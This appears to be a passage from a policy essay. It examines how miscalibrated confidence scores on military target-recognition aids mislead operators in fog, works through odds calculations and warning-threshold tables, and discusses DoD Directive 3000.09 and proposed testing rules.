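Kogler's experiment is the closest to bad weather, but the soldiers received accurate information about an aid that worked equally well in the dark. The West Point experiment separated confidence from accuracy, but used a general description instead of a confidence score for each answer. Its analysis of automation bias also left out the hardest rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, because participants could not check the advice. An operator looking at a tank in thick fog is in much the same position as a participant in those rounds.

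The West Point test also did not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. These errors may be the more common danger in fog, where detectors usually miss targets more often than they misidentify them.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show operators the same vehicles in clear air and in fog, with labels that were right 95% of the time in clear air and 65% in fog. One group would see a confidence score of 0.95 in both conditions, while the other would see the score fall to 0.65 in fog. If the second group accepted far fewer wrong labels and nearly as many right ones, the result would show that calibration helps operators. If both groups accepted the same labels, developers would need another way to prevent the errors.

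### A displayed score helps only if it is right

Even an operator who weighs all the evidence carefully will reach the wrong conclusion from a false score. Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common, and a blurred shape looks to the operator twice as likely to be a truck. The aid says "tank, 0.95", which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the two judgements are independent, the operator can multiply the odds:

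19 × 1/2 = 9.5 to 1 in favour of a tank, or a probability of 90%

If the aid is right only 65% of the time in such fog, the odds from its label are really about 1.86 to 1:

1.86 × 1/2 = 0.93 to 1, or a probability of 48%

The operator should be unsure, but the displayed score makes a tank seem very likely. The operator and the aid are judging from the same foggy view, so their judgements are not independent, and the aid's label adds even less information than this calculation suggests.

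An operator who accepts the label in this case has weighed the other evidence and drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false number, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. Training operators to be less trusting would therefore treat the wrong cause. It could also make them reject good labels in clear air, where the score of 0.95 is correct. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation tells personnel in its standard procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures, not with the operator's psychology.

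A more detailed explanation cannot safely replace a correct score. Detailed information removed the aversion to software in *Black Box Warfare*, but people who are more willing to accept recommendations are not necessarily better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs encourage people to check a recommendation independently. In fog, an independent check may require another sensor.

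### How false warnings teach people to ignore a display

A system could instead keep its scores and add a warning to labels it rates as unreliable. Suppose the warning appears on 80% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. The table applies these rates to the aid from the earlier example.

| | Clear day | Foggy day |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 190 | 130 |
| Wrong labels | 10 | 70 |
| Warnings on right labels | 38 | 26 |
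| Warnings on wrong labels | 8 | 56 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 17% | 68% |

The warning works well on the foggy day, when two out of three warnings are justified. But if nine days in ten are clear, the operator will typically have seen 414 warnings, 342 of them false, before the fog arrives. Most people would learn to dismiss them. If the operator then ignores half of the warnings on the foggy day, 28 wrong labels go unchecked despite a warning, in addition to the 14 that had no warning.

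These numbers are invented, and the military experiments described here did not test false warnings. But Kogler, reviewing earlier work, notes that people typically underuse automation when it is new or does not perform as they expected. The problem could be worse in real fog than in the table, since an out-of-distribution detector with its threshold set on clear images may flag far more than 20% of the correct labels.

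Developers could reduce false warnings by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more of the wrong labels. In this example, suppose a stricter threshold puts warnings on 50% of wrong labels and 2% of right ones. On a clear day, the operator would see about nine warnings, five of them justified. On a foggy day, the operator would see about 38, with 35 justified. The stricter threshold flags fewer wrong labels, but an operator who has learned to believe the warnings may catch more errors overall.

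Another option is to report on the conditions instead of flagging individual labels. The system could show the operator a single message that 13 of every 20 labels were right in earlier tests at the current visibility and range. DARPA's competency programme aimed to produce reports of this kind. The message would rarely appear in clear weather and would give the operator a usable number. Commanders could also use it to judge when to slow down, which they can't do from a score beside each vehicle.

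Scores that are too low cause a similar loss of trust. A cautious developer might display 0.65 in all weather to avoid misleading anyone in fog. An operator who needs a score near 0.95 before recommending an attack would then reject all 190 correct labels on the clear day. The operator would soon stop using the system or stop reading the score.

### Do the rules cover a wrong confidence score?

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department updated it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

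Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. They say these systems have escaped scrutiny because people assume that they preserve human judgement. In their view, the software has already shaped the decision before a person sees it. In their example, a system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level.

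The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets and point them out to an operator. The same recognition model could therefore fall under the directive when it is part of a missile system and outside it when an analyst uses it on a computer. This difference is hard to justify, because a wrong identification with a confidence score of 0.95 could contribute to an attack in either case.

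The directive does not solve the calibration problem, even for the weapons it covers. It calls for tests to ensure that weapons function as anticipated in realistic operational environments. Those environments should include fog and snow wherever a force expects to fight in them, but test results averaged over all weather could still hide overconfidence in fog.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend extending the directive to decision-support systems, naming a person accountable for each engagement, and requiring operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They also ask for more testing before a standard assessment framework is ready. Congress assigned that framework to a Pentagon team in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year. Their proposed acquisition standards cover reliability and monitoring but do not specifically require confidence levels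 to match accuracy.

Careful human review is a sensible requirement, but it is less effective in fog. In Kogler's study, soldiers wearing the darkest goggles apparently corrected fewer than a third of the aid's mistakes, even though they knew how unreliable it was. A rule that relies on review therefore needs a further condition, such as requiring evidence from a second sensor when visibility is too poor for the reviewer to identify the target independently.

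International guidance emphasises training. Kahn and colleagues quote the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 and which urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from a UN group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. Neither passage calls on developers to check confidence scores in operational weather, and without that check trainers would have no reliable figures to teach.

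Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest changing the law on proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If software helped select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, the law could either presume the strike is illegal or allow it only against a high-value target. They propose this because software could greatly increase the number of lawful attacks, not because of recognition errors. The change might also limit the damage from confident mistakes, but only partly, because if the system has labelled a bus "armoured carrier", the estimate of civilian harm will probably be wrong too.

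President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In July, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated rather than replaced, because there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

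A useful testing rule could be adopted before that definition is agreed, because it could apply to any system that displays a confidence score for a military target. For each kind of weather in which a force plans to use the system, the developer would report how often labels were right at the scores operators act on and how many targets the system missed. The test should then be repeated with trained operators under realistic time pressure, to count how many wrong labels they accept and how many right ones they reject.
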